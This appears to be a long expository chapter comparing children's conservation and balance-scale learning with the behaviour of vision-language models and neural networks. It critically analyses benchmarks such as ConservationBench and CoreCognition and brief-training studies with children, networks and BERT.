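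This is a different problem from misinterpreting the question, and it calls for a different change to the task. Miller and her colleagues made the one-to-one matching more conspicuous, and young children then conserved more often, provided that the sets were small. A study by Rybash, Roodin and Sullivan gives some evidence of yet another difficulty with liquids, which is that children forget how things looked before the pouring. (Brief training also leads some children who fail to start conserving, which gives separate evidence of what they already knew.)

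### ConservationBench

Vision-language models are language models that accept images as well as text. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 of them on ConservationBench, a set of conservation tasks with the kind of control that the bear experiment lacked.

The researchers filmed 192 videos, 48 each for number, length, volume and size. In them, someone spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, pours liquid into a glass of a different shape or reshapes a lump of playdough. Each video has a partner in which the quantity does change: an extra coin joins the row as it spreads, an extendable straw changes length, or some of the liquid or playdough stays behind. Both videos come with the same question and the same three possible answers. The models received 3 to 16 still frames from each video, in order. The researchers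 also varied how they selected the frames and worded the question, which made 60 versions of every video and 23,040 questions in all.

The coin videos show why the pairs are useful. Both videos end with one row longer than the other, but the longer row has more coins only in the control video. The table shows how often various ways of answering would be correct.

| Way of answering | Coins only spread out | Coin added to the spread row | Both correct |
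|---|---|---|---|
| Always "same" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Name the longer row | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guess among three options | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Compare the numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A preschooler who judges by length would get all of these controls right, so neither the controls alone nor Piaget's task alone would show that a child has a concept of number.

Six people answered a sample of 864 questions and got 98% right. The models averaged between about 20% and 69%. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, with a correlation of −0.51 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). This suggests that the models differed more in how readily they answered "same" than in how well they understood conservation. If understanding had been the main difference, the two scores should have risen together. The next table gives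 some of the results, in percentages.

| | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed | Average | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 44 | 69 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 36 | 64 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 45 | 60 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Instruct | 65 | 52 | 58 | 31 |
| InternVL3.5 1B MPO | 96 | 2 | 49 | 2 |
| InternVL-Chat V1.2 Plus | 1 | 52 | 26 | 0 |

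InternVL3.5 1B MPO, a small model, got almost everything right when the quantity stayed the same and almost nothing right when it changed. Its average score still ranked it 20th out of 112 models. InternVL-Chat V1.2 Plus, by contrast, almost never answered "same" when that was correct. It scored 52% on the controls, about what it would get by guessing between the other two options.

Luo, Li and colleagues compare both the average and the pair scores with a chance level of one in three. That is correct for a single question with three options, but someone who guesses independently on two such questions gets both right only one time in nine:

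1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 ≈ 11%.

The paper notes that only three models got more than a third of the pairs right. Measured against the correct chance level, 27 models did better than guessing, but the other 85 did not.

For the average, one in three is too low a bar. A model that cannot tell the two videos apart will answer "same" equally often for both. Suppose it does so with probability *s*. It is then right about a proportion *s* of the videos where the quantity stays the same, and at most 1 − *s* of the controls, so its average is at most

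(*s* + (1 − *s*)) / 2 = 1/2.

Nineteen of the models averaged more than 50%, several of them only barely. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have answered "same" at least 38 percentage points more often when that was true than when it was false. This is a selectivity of at least 0.38, as measured in the car-wash experiments, compared with at least 0.97 for people.

The paper's title is therefore too strong for the best of these models, which responded to some difference between the videos. But that difference may have been something simpler than quantity, such as liquid visible in the first glass after the pouring.

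### Blank images

To find out why models favour "same", Luo, Li and colleagues replaced every frame with a plain white image and asked 62 of the models the same questions. The models still answered "same" 86%, 72% and 75% of the time across the three groups of questions.

The paper defines these groups inconsistently. The main text groups the questions by the correct answer for the original video, while a caption groups them by the answer the model gave when it was given the real frames. The caption is more plausible, because the white images contain no information about which video they replaced.

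This affects one of the paper's main claims, that models do worse on conservation with real images than without images. The researchers compare the 86% with the roughly 60% of conserving videos that models got right. If the caption is correct, they should have used the share of "same" answers across all three groups, which must be between 72% and 86%. The claim still holds, since even 72% is more than 60%, but the difference may be smaller than the paper suggests.

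White images are not a perfectly neutral control, since two rows with no coins do have the same number. But when the researchers left out images altogether, models answered "same" about 70% of the time. In a smaller test of ten models that added "I don't know" as an option, the models that answered "same" most often without real images still tended to have the best conservation scores.

A correct "same" is therefore poor evidence that a model understood what happened in a video. Models have presumably learned from texts about Piaget's experiments that pouring a liquid does not change its amount. A model may have learned this as a principle about quantities or only as the usual reply to such questions, and tests with blank images cannot show which.

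### Missing knowledge or missed changes?

Luo, Li and colleagues think the models fail to extract the state of the objects from the images and track it as it changes. They conclude that a lack of knowledge is not the main deficit. If they are right, the models resemble Gelman's four-year-old with ten checkers, who has a concept of number but hasn't encoded the numbers of checkers in front of her.

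Some evidence for this comes from inside one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the quantity changed and the model wrongly answered "same", it was more confident than when it answered correctly. It also gave more attention to the first frame and less to the later ones. One would expect this if the model judged from the starting arrangement and neglected what followed. But the researchers call the analysis preliminary and did not alter the model's attention to test whether its answers would improve.

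Giving the models more frames produced no reliable improvement. Telling them that the images showed a continuous process helped slightly with number and length, while asking them to first describe what happened and then answer made them worse. Neither instruction had a clear effect on volume and size. Among the 15 best models, neither the wording nor the number of frames made a significant difference.

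A more direct test is to take vision out of the task. If poor vision were the whole problem, a good written description should solve it. Luo, Li and colleagues gave 12 models descriptions in place of the images, with these results:

| | Correct when quantity unchanged | Correct when quantity changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 78% | 6% |
| Length | 85% | 11% |
| Volume | 1% | 80% |
| Size | 4% | 68% |

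The models kept answering "same" for number and length, but for volume and size they almost always said that the amount had changed when it hadn't. The researchers suggest that a description of liquid being poured or playdough changing shape triggers a rule that a change in appearance means a change in quantity. Preschoolers make much the same mistake with Piaget's glasses. The models were given no images here, so misreading an image can't explain their mistake.

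The descriptions may have been faulty. Another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote them, and it got only 22% of the control videos right on the same test. Human reviewers checked the descriptions, but if a description left out the extra coin, no reader could have known about it. This could explain the low scores for number and length when the quantity changed. It is less convincing for volume, where a reader who knows that pouring preserves the amount needs to learn only that someone poured all the liquid from one glass into another.

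So the conclusion that the models have the knowledge and merely fail to track visual change goes beyond the evidence. In an appendix, the researchers themselves say that the descriptions show a deficit in physical reasoning, not just in visual processing. The models may know conservation as a general statement but not apply it when a description draws attention to appearances, which would make appearance a misapplied concept. But the result would look the same if they had learned only the statement and had no usable concept of conservation.

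The researchers also tried explaining conservation to 12 models before asking the question. The models then answered correctly for 68% to 86% of the videos where the quantity stayed the same, depending on the type of quantity, but for only 1% to 13% of the controls. Luo, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not simply misunderstood the task. But the researchers had told the models that quantities stay the same despite changes in appearance, which is a strong hint to answer "same". An instruction to check whether anything had been added or left behind would have been more informative.

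Larger models did somewhat better on the controls. Size accounted for 24% of the variation in those scores, but only 2% of the variation in scores when the quantity stayed the same. The paper describes this as a growing bias towards answering that the quantity has changed. That bias should also have lowered larger models' scores when the quantity stayed the same, but there was hardly any sign of this, so part of the improvement may be real.

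### Two earlier benchmarks

Several of the same researchers had come to almost the opposite conclusion in *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation Without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models. In one kind of task, a model saw three images, from before, during and after a rearrangement. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, got 97% of these tasks right. But the quantity stayed the same in all four rearrangements the paper describes, so a model could have got a perfect score by always answering "same". InternVL3.5 1B MPO's results on ConservationBench show that a score of 97% proves little without a control.

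In the study's other tasks, the models saw only an image of the final arrangement and had to compare the quantities. GPT-4o got 31% of these right, and only 22% of the 95 about number. Its wrong answers on those 95 were all the opposite of what a child judging by length would say. Luo, Lyu and colleagues infer that it picked the more tightly packed row as having more objects.

GPT-4o therefore seems to have judged number by density in single pictures, but it answered "same" when shown a hand moving the objects. Its errors were too consistent to be guesses, but they don't show whether it could have counted the objects if asked.

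The other benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions covering twelve basic abilities, including conservation. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) used it to test 230 models. People got 89% of the conservation questions right, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 82% and GPT-4o 70%. The Qwen model's score was close to the human one, but the same model later failed 78% of ConservationBench's controls.

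Li, Gao and colleagues introduced a control, which they call concept hacking, to check whether models were using shortcuts. They altered the pictures for 45 of the benchmark's questions so that the opposite answer became correct, but kept the wording of the questions and the irrelevant details the same. One of the original questions is about a bridge of constant width that seems to get narrower in the distance. A model could answer it correctly because it understands perspective or because it has learned what people usually say about bridges. Only a model that understands perspective should also get the altered version right.

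The researchers interpret the four possible results as follows.

| Original question | Altered question | Li, Gao and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Has the core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Uses a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | Lacks the core knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | Lacks the core knowledge |

Most models scored above chance on both sets of questions but below people. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, and others did the reverse. Larger models were not reliably better.

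This scheme exposes undeserved success well, but it can't distinguish an absent concept from a misapplied one. A child who judges number by length fails Piaget's task and passes the version with an added coin, so she counts as lacking the knowledge under the third row of the table. Yet the magic studies show that a child of that age may well have a concept of number. A model that uses a shortcut may likewise have the target concept but not use it on these questions.

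Another result in the paper gives some reason to think that this happens. Li, Gao and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting the models, including asking them to think step by step and offering a $200 tip. The most effective was a short description of the concept being tested, which raised accuracy by over 6%. They suggest that the description helped the models retrieve knowledge they already had. For conservation, though, such a description may also give away the usual answer, as in the later ConservationBench experiment. Adding the description to the altered questions, where the usual answer is wrong, would distinguish between the two explanations.

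### Models from 2026

The newest models in ConservationBench date from 2025, and several generations have followed. Studies of these later models have tested visual perception more broadly. Perception matters here because a model that can't see how many coins there are will fail a conservation task even if it has the concept of conservation.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, arranged in groups of four close variants, to test whether models fail elementary tasks because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers to all four variants in a group, the average fell to 86%. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's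 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all models, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with text. But the best five models gave at least one correct answer in every group. Some questions, such as one that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, are very hard to get right by luck. For these models, inconsistent use therefore explains most failures better than a missing ability does.

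Models still do poorly on some other visual tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 problems of 17 kinds, including counting the separate regions in a picture and finding shapes that occur only once. Three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models tested, solved nine of the 85 problems and none in 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5 solved three problems. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in tasks that are easy for people. Its 2,876 questions had passed checks for ambiguity, so it is less likely that the models merely misunderstood them.

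A model could therefore fail the coin task because it cannot detect the extra coin, because it detects the coin but relies on something else, or because it has no usable concept of number. Researchers could narrow this down by showing the model the final frame in a separate conversation and asking how many coins are in each row. If it counts seven and eight there, but answers that the rows are equal when shown the whole sequence, an inability to detect the extra coin does not explain the error.

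## Teaching as a test: training studies with children

Teaching a child who fails a test is another way to find out what she knows. If she passes after a short lesson, also solves related problems that nobody taught her, and can still do both weeks later, she probably already had a concept of number and the lesson got her to use it. A short lesson is hardly enough time to build one from nothing. If she needs months of teaching and improves only on problems like those in the lessons, she probably had to build the concept.

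Gelman made this argument in her 1978 review, suggesting that many training studies uncover a capacity the child already has. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, later supported it with Piaget's own principle that children can learn only what they can fit into a mental structure they already have. If that is right, a preschooler who learns to conserve must already have had at least part of the structure that conservation requires.

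However, speed, transfer and retention can each mislead. A child can learn something simple quickly without having known it before. Transfer is more convincing, but if "the same" is the right answer in both the lessons and the later tests, a habit of saying so will transfer just as well as an understanding of quantity. Retention helps to show that a lesson did more than hint at the answer the experimenter wanted. In 1970, Peters taught kindergartners conservation of number in three ways, and all three groups did better than untaught children immediately afterwards. *The Conservation of Number* (Platner, 1976) reports that only two of the groups still did better after a long break.

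### Learning to ignore length

In 1969, Gelman ran a training experiment with five-year-olds who had failed tests of conservation of number, length, liquid and clay. In each problem, a child saw either three rows of chips, two with the same number, or three sticks, two of the same length. The experimenter asked the child to point to two that were the same, or two that were different, and then told her whether she was right.

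Each problem had six trials. In the first, the two rows with the same number of chips were also equally spaced and lined up with each other, so a child could answer correctly by attending to either number or appearance. In the next four, the experimenter rearranged the rows so that a child who went by appearance would be wrong. The last trial had no irrelevant cues. The children worked through 192 trials across 32 problems, half about number and half about length.

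The children soon learned to choose by quantity. The next day they got nearly all the number and length conservation tasks right, and could justify their answers. They also got most of the liquid and clay tasks right, although the training had involved neither material. The improvement was still there two to three weeks later.

Gelman also had two control groups. One practised picking out same and different objects, with feedback, but without comparing quantities. The other worked on the same number and length problems as the trained children, but without feedback. Platner reports that some children in this second group learned to conserve to a limited extent, with almost no transfer to liquid and clay. Practice alone was therefore not enough, and the children needed to find out which feature counted.

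Gelman at first described this as training in what to attend to. In their later review, Gelman and Baillargeon consider another explanation, that the feedback made children notice a conflict between how the rows looked and how many chips they contained. But they point out that a child with no notion of quantity would have had no conflict to notice. On either explanation, the children had been misapplying the concept of length.

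Still, 192 trials with feedback is a lot of teaching, and some children may have learned something cruder. Platner's summary of the results mentions general rules such as "it doesn't matter what you do". That rule alone could not solve the training problems, because the child had to work out which rows matched. But ruling it out for liquid and clay would require tests in which the amount sometimes changes.

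### Counting first, or just listening

Gold used far less teaching in a 1978 experiment with children of about five and a half. The children saw eight pairs of rows, already arranged in the way that misleads children in Piaget's task. Gold had them count each row before saying whether the numbers were equal. Of the 29 children, 22 then passed one standard test of number conservation and 20 passed another. Six weeks later, 22 passed a test with number, 20 passed one with beads and 19 passed one with liquid. After 14 weeks the scores were slightly higher. Another 19 children saw the same rows but were not told to count, and none passed any of these tests.

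Telling children to count gives them no hint that spreading out a row leaves its number unchanged, so they must have supplied that idea themselves. Gold thought they had simply reinterpreted the experimenter's question. Counting doesn't help with liquid, so the children who passed the liquid test had carried over something more general, either about quantity or about what the experimenter wanted to know.

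Gelman later gave three- and four-year-olds similar practice in counting sets of three and four objects. To her surprise, they then conserved with sets of up to ten. In 1978 she had limited her claims about young children to sets of two to five.

Botvin and Murray (1975) worked with first-graders who had failed to conserve mass, weight, amount and number. In one condition, two of these children sat at a table with three who could conserve. The experimenter asked each child about mass and weight, then left the five to discuss their different answers and reach an agreement. In the other condition, children who had failed only watched the questioning and heard the conflicting answers.

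Both groups improved dramatically and by about the same amount. They also improved on two quantities that had not come up at the table, number and either amount or length (Gelman's two accounts of the experiment differ on which). Gelman asks how hearing a disagreement could turn a child into a conserver unless the child already knew something about which changes affect a quantity.

The children might have copied the answer "the same", but they don't seem to have copied the reasons. The original conservers tended to say that one dimension made up for another, or that the change could be undone. The newly successful children more often said that nothing had been added or taken away, or that the change didn't matter. Younger children made the same distinction in Gelman's magic studies. But first-graders are close to the age at which most children conserve number without lessons, so many of them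 may have been about to work it out anyway.

### Do correct answers count without explanations?

Piaget suspected that many successful training studies had used rewards to produce correct answers without giving children the logical structure behind those answers. His followers therefore usually wanted children to explain their answers as well.

Whether the teaching worked at all can depend on this requirement. Roll (1970) taught Colombian kindergartners using seven dolls and seven beds. The experimenter took the dolls off the beds and arranged them in either one row twice as long as the row of beds or two rows each the same length as it. The experimenter then asked whether there were more dolls, more beds or the same number of each, and put the dolls back on the beds so the child could check. Each child did this four times a day on 11 days over a month. The table shows how many children conserved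 afterwards, according to Platner.

| | Correct answer | Correct justification |
|---|---|---|
| Trained children | 11 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Comparison children | 4 of 28 | 3 of 28 |

Most of the trained children answered as if they had learned to conserve, but very few gave justifications that showed it. Nine of the 11 successful children kept to their answer when the experimenter suggested that the longer row had more, which shows that they were not just agreeing with the adult. But "just the same" had been the correct answer on all 44 training trials, so they might have kept to it out of habit.

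A child's failure to explain an answer is not strong evidence of a missing concept either, because explaining is an additional skill. A good explanation that the child has not heard from anyone else is more informative, which is why the reasons that Botvin and Murray's children gave matter. Bearison also obtained such explanations in *Role of measurement operations in the acquisition of conservation*. He had 17 kindergartners who could not conserve compare amounts of liquid by counting equal units of it. They then conserved area, mass, number and length as well, and their explanations resembled those of 17 children who had learned to conserve without training. The effects lasted seven months.

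### The child's starting level

Inhelder, Sinclair and Bovet, who worked with Piaget in Geneva, argued in their 1974 book *Learning and the Development of Cognition* that training helps a child only if she already understands the concept to some degree. They also argued that she benefits more if she understands more at the start.

In one of their experiments, a child saw a crooked road made of matches and had to build a straight road of the same length from shorter matches. Many children made the straight road end level with the crooked one, though a straight road has to stick out further to be as long. When another layout drew attention to the separate matches, most children counted them and used the same number, forgetting that theirs were shorter. The experimenters confronted the children with these contradictions. Those who had started at a higher level gained the most.

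The two sides agree about what learning requires, even though this finding might seem to contradict Gelman. If only children with part of a concept can learn the rest quickly, quick learning is a sign that a child already had part of it. The two sides disagree about how many of the children who fail Piaget's tasks already have part of the concept. The experiment with matches could not settle that, because all the children in it could already conserve number. Norton (1980), in *Task Orders and Stages of Development in Conservation Training*, notes that a psychologist outside Piaget's school might call all of these children partial conservers.

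Brainerd (1977) questioned the evidence that children's starting level affects how much they learn from training. Many studies had relied on a high correlation between scores before and after training, but scores can correlate highly even when all the children learn the same amount. If one child goes from 1 point to 3 and another from 3 to 5, the scores correlate perfectly, although both children gained 2 points. When Brainerd compared the average gains in several of these studies, he found only small differences between children who had failed every pretest and those who had passed some.

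Norton's own results, from 126 children in kindergarten and first grade, partly support each side. She used roads of matches like those used in Geneva but varied the order of the problems. When the problems went from easy to hard, or alternated between levels of difficulty while getting harder, about the same proportion of complete and partial nonconservers improved. Only the partial nonconservers improved when the hardest problem came first, or when children were tested repeatedly without training. Among the children who improved, the complete nonconservers gained as much as the others. If Norton had used only the hard-first order, she might have concluded that the children who failed every pretest had no understanding to build on.

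Curcio, Robbins and Ela (1971) worked with children who knew that spreading their fingers did not change how many they had, but who failed the same test with other objects. The experimenters put rings on the children's fingers, had them spread one hand, then took the rings off and laid them on the table in the same arrangement. Eleven of 16 children then conserved with objects. Another 16 who had passed the same pretests practised counting or adding and subtracting instead, and seven of them succeeded. Platner reports that the researchers concluded that both the kind of training and the child's starting point matter. The ring training seems to have helped the 11 children extend a concept they already used with their own fingers.

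### The balance scale

Researchers usually measure a child's starting level with a test, and two children can get the same score for different reasons. Robert Siegler examined this possibility in *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976), using a balance scale with four pegs on each side. The experimenter puts metal weights, all equally heavy, on the pegs while two blocks hold the beam level, and the child predicts which side will go down once the blocks are gone.

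The answer depends on torque, the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the centre. Three weights on the second peg to the left have a torque of 3 × 2 = 6, and two weights on the fourth peg to the right have a torque of 2 × 4 = 8, so the right side goes down. If there are weights on several pegs, one adds up the torques on each side:

torque = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …,

where each *w* is the number of weights on a peg and each *d* is that peg's distance from the centre.

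Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. With Rule I, a child compares only the number of weights. With Rule II, she also looks at distance, but only if the weights are equal. With Rule III, she always considers both, and guesses if one side has more weight and the other more distance. With Rule IV, she compares torques. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers each rule should produce.

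| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, equal distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More weight on one side, equal distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal weights, more distance on one side | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight and distance opposed, side with more weight falls | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Weight and distance opposed, side with more distance falls | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
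| Weight and distance opposed, scale balances | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

The errors are more informative than the total score. For example, a child who follows Rule I always gets the fourth kind of problem right, while a teenager who has moved on to Rule III should get it wrong two times in three. Siegler calls the last three rows conflict problems, but weight alone gives the right answer in the fourth row, so that row would not expose a child who substitutes weight for torque.

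Siegler tested 120 students, from kindergarten to 12th grade, on 30 problems each. According to Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well (1986), in *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam*, 107 of them gave answers that fitted one of the four rules. Rule I fitted the answers of 23 of the 30 five- and six-year-olds. Only five of the 30 oldest participants, aged 16 and 17, used Rule IV.

Next, Siegler took five- and eight-year-olds who all used Rule I and had them predict what the scale would do and then watch it move. Problems with equal weights at unequal distances helped both age groups start using distance. Problems that set weight against distance helped the eight-year-olds but mostly not the five-year-olds. The two groups therefore learned differently from the same problems, even though they had made the same errors for apparently the same reason.

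Siegler suspected that the younger children had not encoded distance, meaning they had not taken in where the weights were. To check, he briefly showed children an arrangement of weights, hid it, and asked them to reproduce it on another scale. The eight-year-olds usually got both the number of weights and their positions right. The five-year-olds tended to put the right number of weights on the wrong pegs.

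He then taught five-year-olds to encode distance by counting the weights and counting the pegs from the centre. Many could then learn from the opposed problems that had not helped children their age before, and the gap between the age groups narrowed.

The eight-year-olds had taken in the distances and answered by weight anyway. The five-year-olds had not taken them in, at least not in a form they could use a few seconds later. They did understand something about distance, though, because they started using it once they saw the scale tip with equal weights. Without the encoding test, their failure to learn from the opposed problems would have looked like good evidence that they lacked the concept. Slow learning can instead mean that the teaching relied on something the child had not noticed.

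Fast learning can also mislead. Hardiman and colleagues mention that Siegler simply told three ten-year-olds the torque rule, and they could then use it. They are very unlikely to have known it already, since only about 20% of adults in several experiments answered in line with it. The children could already count weights and pegs and multiply, so they only had to combine these skills. Their quick success shows only that they had the components of the rule beforehand.

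Some researchers also criticise the classification into rules. Hardiman and colleagues argue that Rule III covers a variety of strategies, such as adding weight and distance instead of multiplying them. They gave 22 university students a series of balance problems and found that many compared a new arrangement with one they had seen before. Schapiro, who simulated the task with a neural network in an honours thesis, cites evidence that children's sensitivity to distance generally increases gradually. If so, some of Siegler's eight-year-olds may have been slightly more inclined to use distance than the five-year-olds from the start, even though both groups' answers fitted the same rule.

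### What children show with their hands

Siegler needed a separate test to find out what children had encoded, but their gestures can also reveal it. In a study by Church and Goldin-Meadow (1986), one child explained her answer to a conservation question by saying that one container was taller than the other, while using her palms to show that the glass was narrow and the dish was wider. She had encoded the widths but didn't mention them. Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer (1999) note that the information in such gestures often appears nowhere in the child's speech.

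If these children have more to build on, they should learn more from teaching. Church and Goldin-Meadow found this for conservation in children aged five to eight. *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow, 1992) gives figures for nine- and ten-year-olds learning to solve problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = _ + 5. Many children add up all the numbers and write 17, or add those before the equal sign and write 12.

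The researchers counted how many of the explanations each child gave before the lesson expressed one idea in speech and a different one in gesture. Of the 13 children who did this in at least half of their explanations, eight later solved both addition problems and untaught multiplication problems. Only six of the other 24 did.

Stone, Webb and Mahootian (1991) found no such relationship in 15-year-olds who were working out what makes a rod bend. Perry and colleagues reply that Stone's team left out every explanation without a meaningful gesture. When Perry's team similarly excluded explanations without gestures from their own data, their effect shrank to 9 of 17 against 5 of 13, a difference well within the range of chance. They think an explanation without gestures should count because it contains only one idea.

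Seven children never gestured, so the second method excludes them. There were 14 successes under both methods, so none of these seven children succeeded. Leaving them out but keeping the original classification gives 8 of 13 against 6 of 17, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. Part of the effect therefore comes from children who did not gesture at all, and a child might not gesture for many reasons. Gestures are good evidence of what a particular child has encoded, but this study is weaker evidence that they predict who will learn.

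Drawing attention to a neglected feature doesn't always lead to correct answers, either. *What Makes Children Change Their Minds?* (Alibali, McNeil and Perrott, 1998) reports a study of 51 fourth-graders who had got six of these equation problems wrong. Earlier work had found that such children often misremember where the equal sign is. Some of the children received four more problems with the equal sign in red, others received the same red-sign problems and a spoken reminder to notice where the sign was, and the rest received ordinary problems. Nobody told the children whether their answers were right.

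The children who heard the reminder were more likely than the others to give up a method they had described in words and to show a new one only in gesture. Immediately afterwards, they also combined different ideas in speech and gesture more often than children who had practised on ordinary problems. But almost all the new methods were wrong, and four weeks later the groups no longer differed clearly in how often they combined ideas this way. Gelman's trained children had received feedback as well as a reason to look at the relevant feature, and the results from her group without feedback had shown how much it mattered. The fourth-graders' wrong answers therefore don't show whether they lacked the idea that both sides of an equation must be equal.

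### Weight and density

Children learn to separate weight from density much more slowly than the children in Gold's and Gelman's studies learned to conserve. TERC developed lessons on matter, weight, volume and density for grades 3 to 5. Pupils who took them made clear progress in grades 3 and 4, but TERC describes the process as "long-drawn".

That is what one would expect if the children had to split an undifferentiated concept in two, whereas a child who merely overlooked number would only need to be made to count. But the comparison is not a fair test of this explanation, because TERC taught whole classes about several related ideas, while Gelman and Gold drilled or questioned children on a narrow task. Pupils might also have needed a long time because they found volume hard to judge, just as the pegs held back Siegler's five-year-olds.

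The pupils who had only their school's ordinary science lessons provide somewhat better evidence. They made very little progress on the questions that required them to rethink their ideas about matter rather than add to what they already knew. TERC concludes that an understanding of density does not simply come with age. Most children, by contrast, come to conserve number without being taught.

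## Teaching as a test: brief training of neural networks

The same lesson on the balance scale helped eight-year-olds but mostly didn't help five-year-olds, and Siegler needed a memory test to find out why. With a neural network, researchers can give the lesson at different points in training and look at the connections directly. McClelland and Jenkins (1991) did this in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* with a small network that learned to predict which side of the scale would go down.

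### A balance scale in 26 units

The network has 20 input units, ten for weight and ten for distance. Each stands for one value on one side, such as three weights on the left or the second peg on the right, so a problem switches on four units. Nothing in this code tells the network that three is more than two. Between the inputs and the two outputs are four hidden units, two of which receive only weight and two only distance. A hidden unit multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns the total *n* into an activation between 0 and 1:

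*h* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*n*)).

The output units do the same with the hidden activations. One stands for "left side down" and the other for "right side down". If their activations differ by less than a third, the answer counts as "balance".

The connections start with small random strengths. In each round of training, the network works through 100 problems, and a procedure adjusts every connection in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the errors. McClelland and Jenkins assumed that children have more experience with differences in weight than in distance, so they made problems with equal distances five or ten times as likely to appear as any other problem.

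The network went through Siegler's rules in roughly the order that children do. After both 20 and 40 rounds, it compared only the numbers of weights, as a child following Rule I does. But the distance connections, which were still close to their random starting values at round 20, had begun to respond to distance by round 40, though too weakly to move the output away from "balance".

At each of these points, McClelland and Jenkins gave the network problems that set weight against distance, along with the right answers. At round 40, after one pass through the set, the network began using distance when the weights were equal (Rule II). At round 20, the same problems made its answers worse and closer to random. A network that doesn't represent distance can only treat such problems as contradictory evidence about weight, since the heavier side sometimes falls and sometimes rises. The network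 had followed the same rule at both points, but its response to the training showed that its representation of distance was absent at round 20 and weak at round 40.

The learning procedure explains part of the difference. It changes the connection from an input *x* to a hidden unit *h* in proportion to

*x* · *h*(1 − *h*) · (*v*₁*e*₁ + *v*₂*e*₂),

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the strengths of the hidden unit's connections to the two outputs, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the outputs' error signals. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are close to zero, even a large error hardly changes the incoming connection. A hidden unit that already affects the output a little learns much faster.

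Jenkins checked this explanation with a network whose distance connections were untrained. Training it on problems that set weight against distance did not change its answers. Jenkins then trained only the distance part, to register which side's weights were farther out. This did not change the answers either, but training on the same opposed problems afterwards did. The network now solved half of the problems in which the side with more distance falls and half of those in which the scale balances, up from none. Siegler's five-year-olds also became able to learn from opposed problems once they could encode distance.

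Learners can improve just by taking a test. In 2009, Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* compared a similar network with 314 children aged six to ten. The children saw a series of problems with equal weights, in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank. Eleven children answered correctly only while the difference was large enough, which suggests a weak sensitivity to distance. Another 26 began to answer correctly during the series and continued to do so even when the difference was small again, although nobody had told them whether they were right. The original network could not do this because its connections were fixed during testing. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and a mechanism that adjusted the influence of weight and distance after each answer to make the network's own response more definite. About 5% of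 its test sessions then showed the same lasting improvement. Researchers who test a learner, teach it and test it again therefore need a comparison group that takes both tests without the lesson.

### Four hundred sentences for BERT

Min and colleagues used brief training to test their two explanations of why BERT judges entailment by shared words. If training BERT on a few examples of one construction also improved its performance on others, it probably already represented who did what in a sentence.

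Min and colleagues' most effective method was to take a sentence from the MNLI collection and swap its subject and object. "The carriage made a lot of noise" became "A lot of noise made the carriage", and they labelled the pair "not entailed". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to BERT's fine-tuning data, and even the largest set was well under 1% of the total. They repeated the training 15 times for each size and compared the resulting networks with 100 trained without the added pairs.

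The test was HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had generated from templates to expose this and related shortcuts. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right. On pairs where the words overlap but the first sentence does not entail the second, accuracy rose from 28% to 46% with the smallest set, 71% with the middle one and 73% with the largest. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 84%.

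BERT also improved on constructions that the lesson had not included. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on relative clauses such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", which does not entail "The banker called the tourists". Passives were the exception. BERT correctly rejected the inference from sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers" only 1% of the time without the lesson, 29% with 405 examples and 13% with 1,215. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had mostly missed a connection, but that it may lack an adequate representation of passives.

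### Better understanding or more caution?

Those figures cover only pairs for which word overlap gives the wrong answer. On pairs for which overlap gives the right answer, accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. BERT had become less likely to answer "entailed" in general, and this alone would raise its score on the first group.

One way to allow for this is the selectivity measure from the car-wash experiments. BERT accepted 96% of the entailed pairs and 72% of the others before the lesson, a selectivity of 0.24. With the largest set it accepted 77% and 27%, a selectivity of 0.50. But a network that accepts nearly everything has little room to show a difference, so selectivity can rise simply because the network has become more cautious. Psychologists often use another measure to separate sensitivity from bias:

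d′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F).

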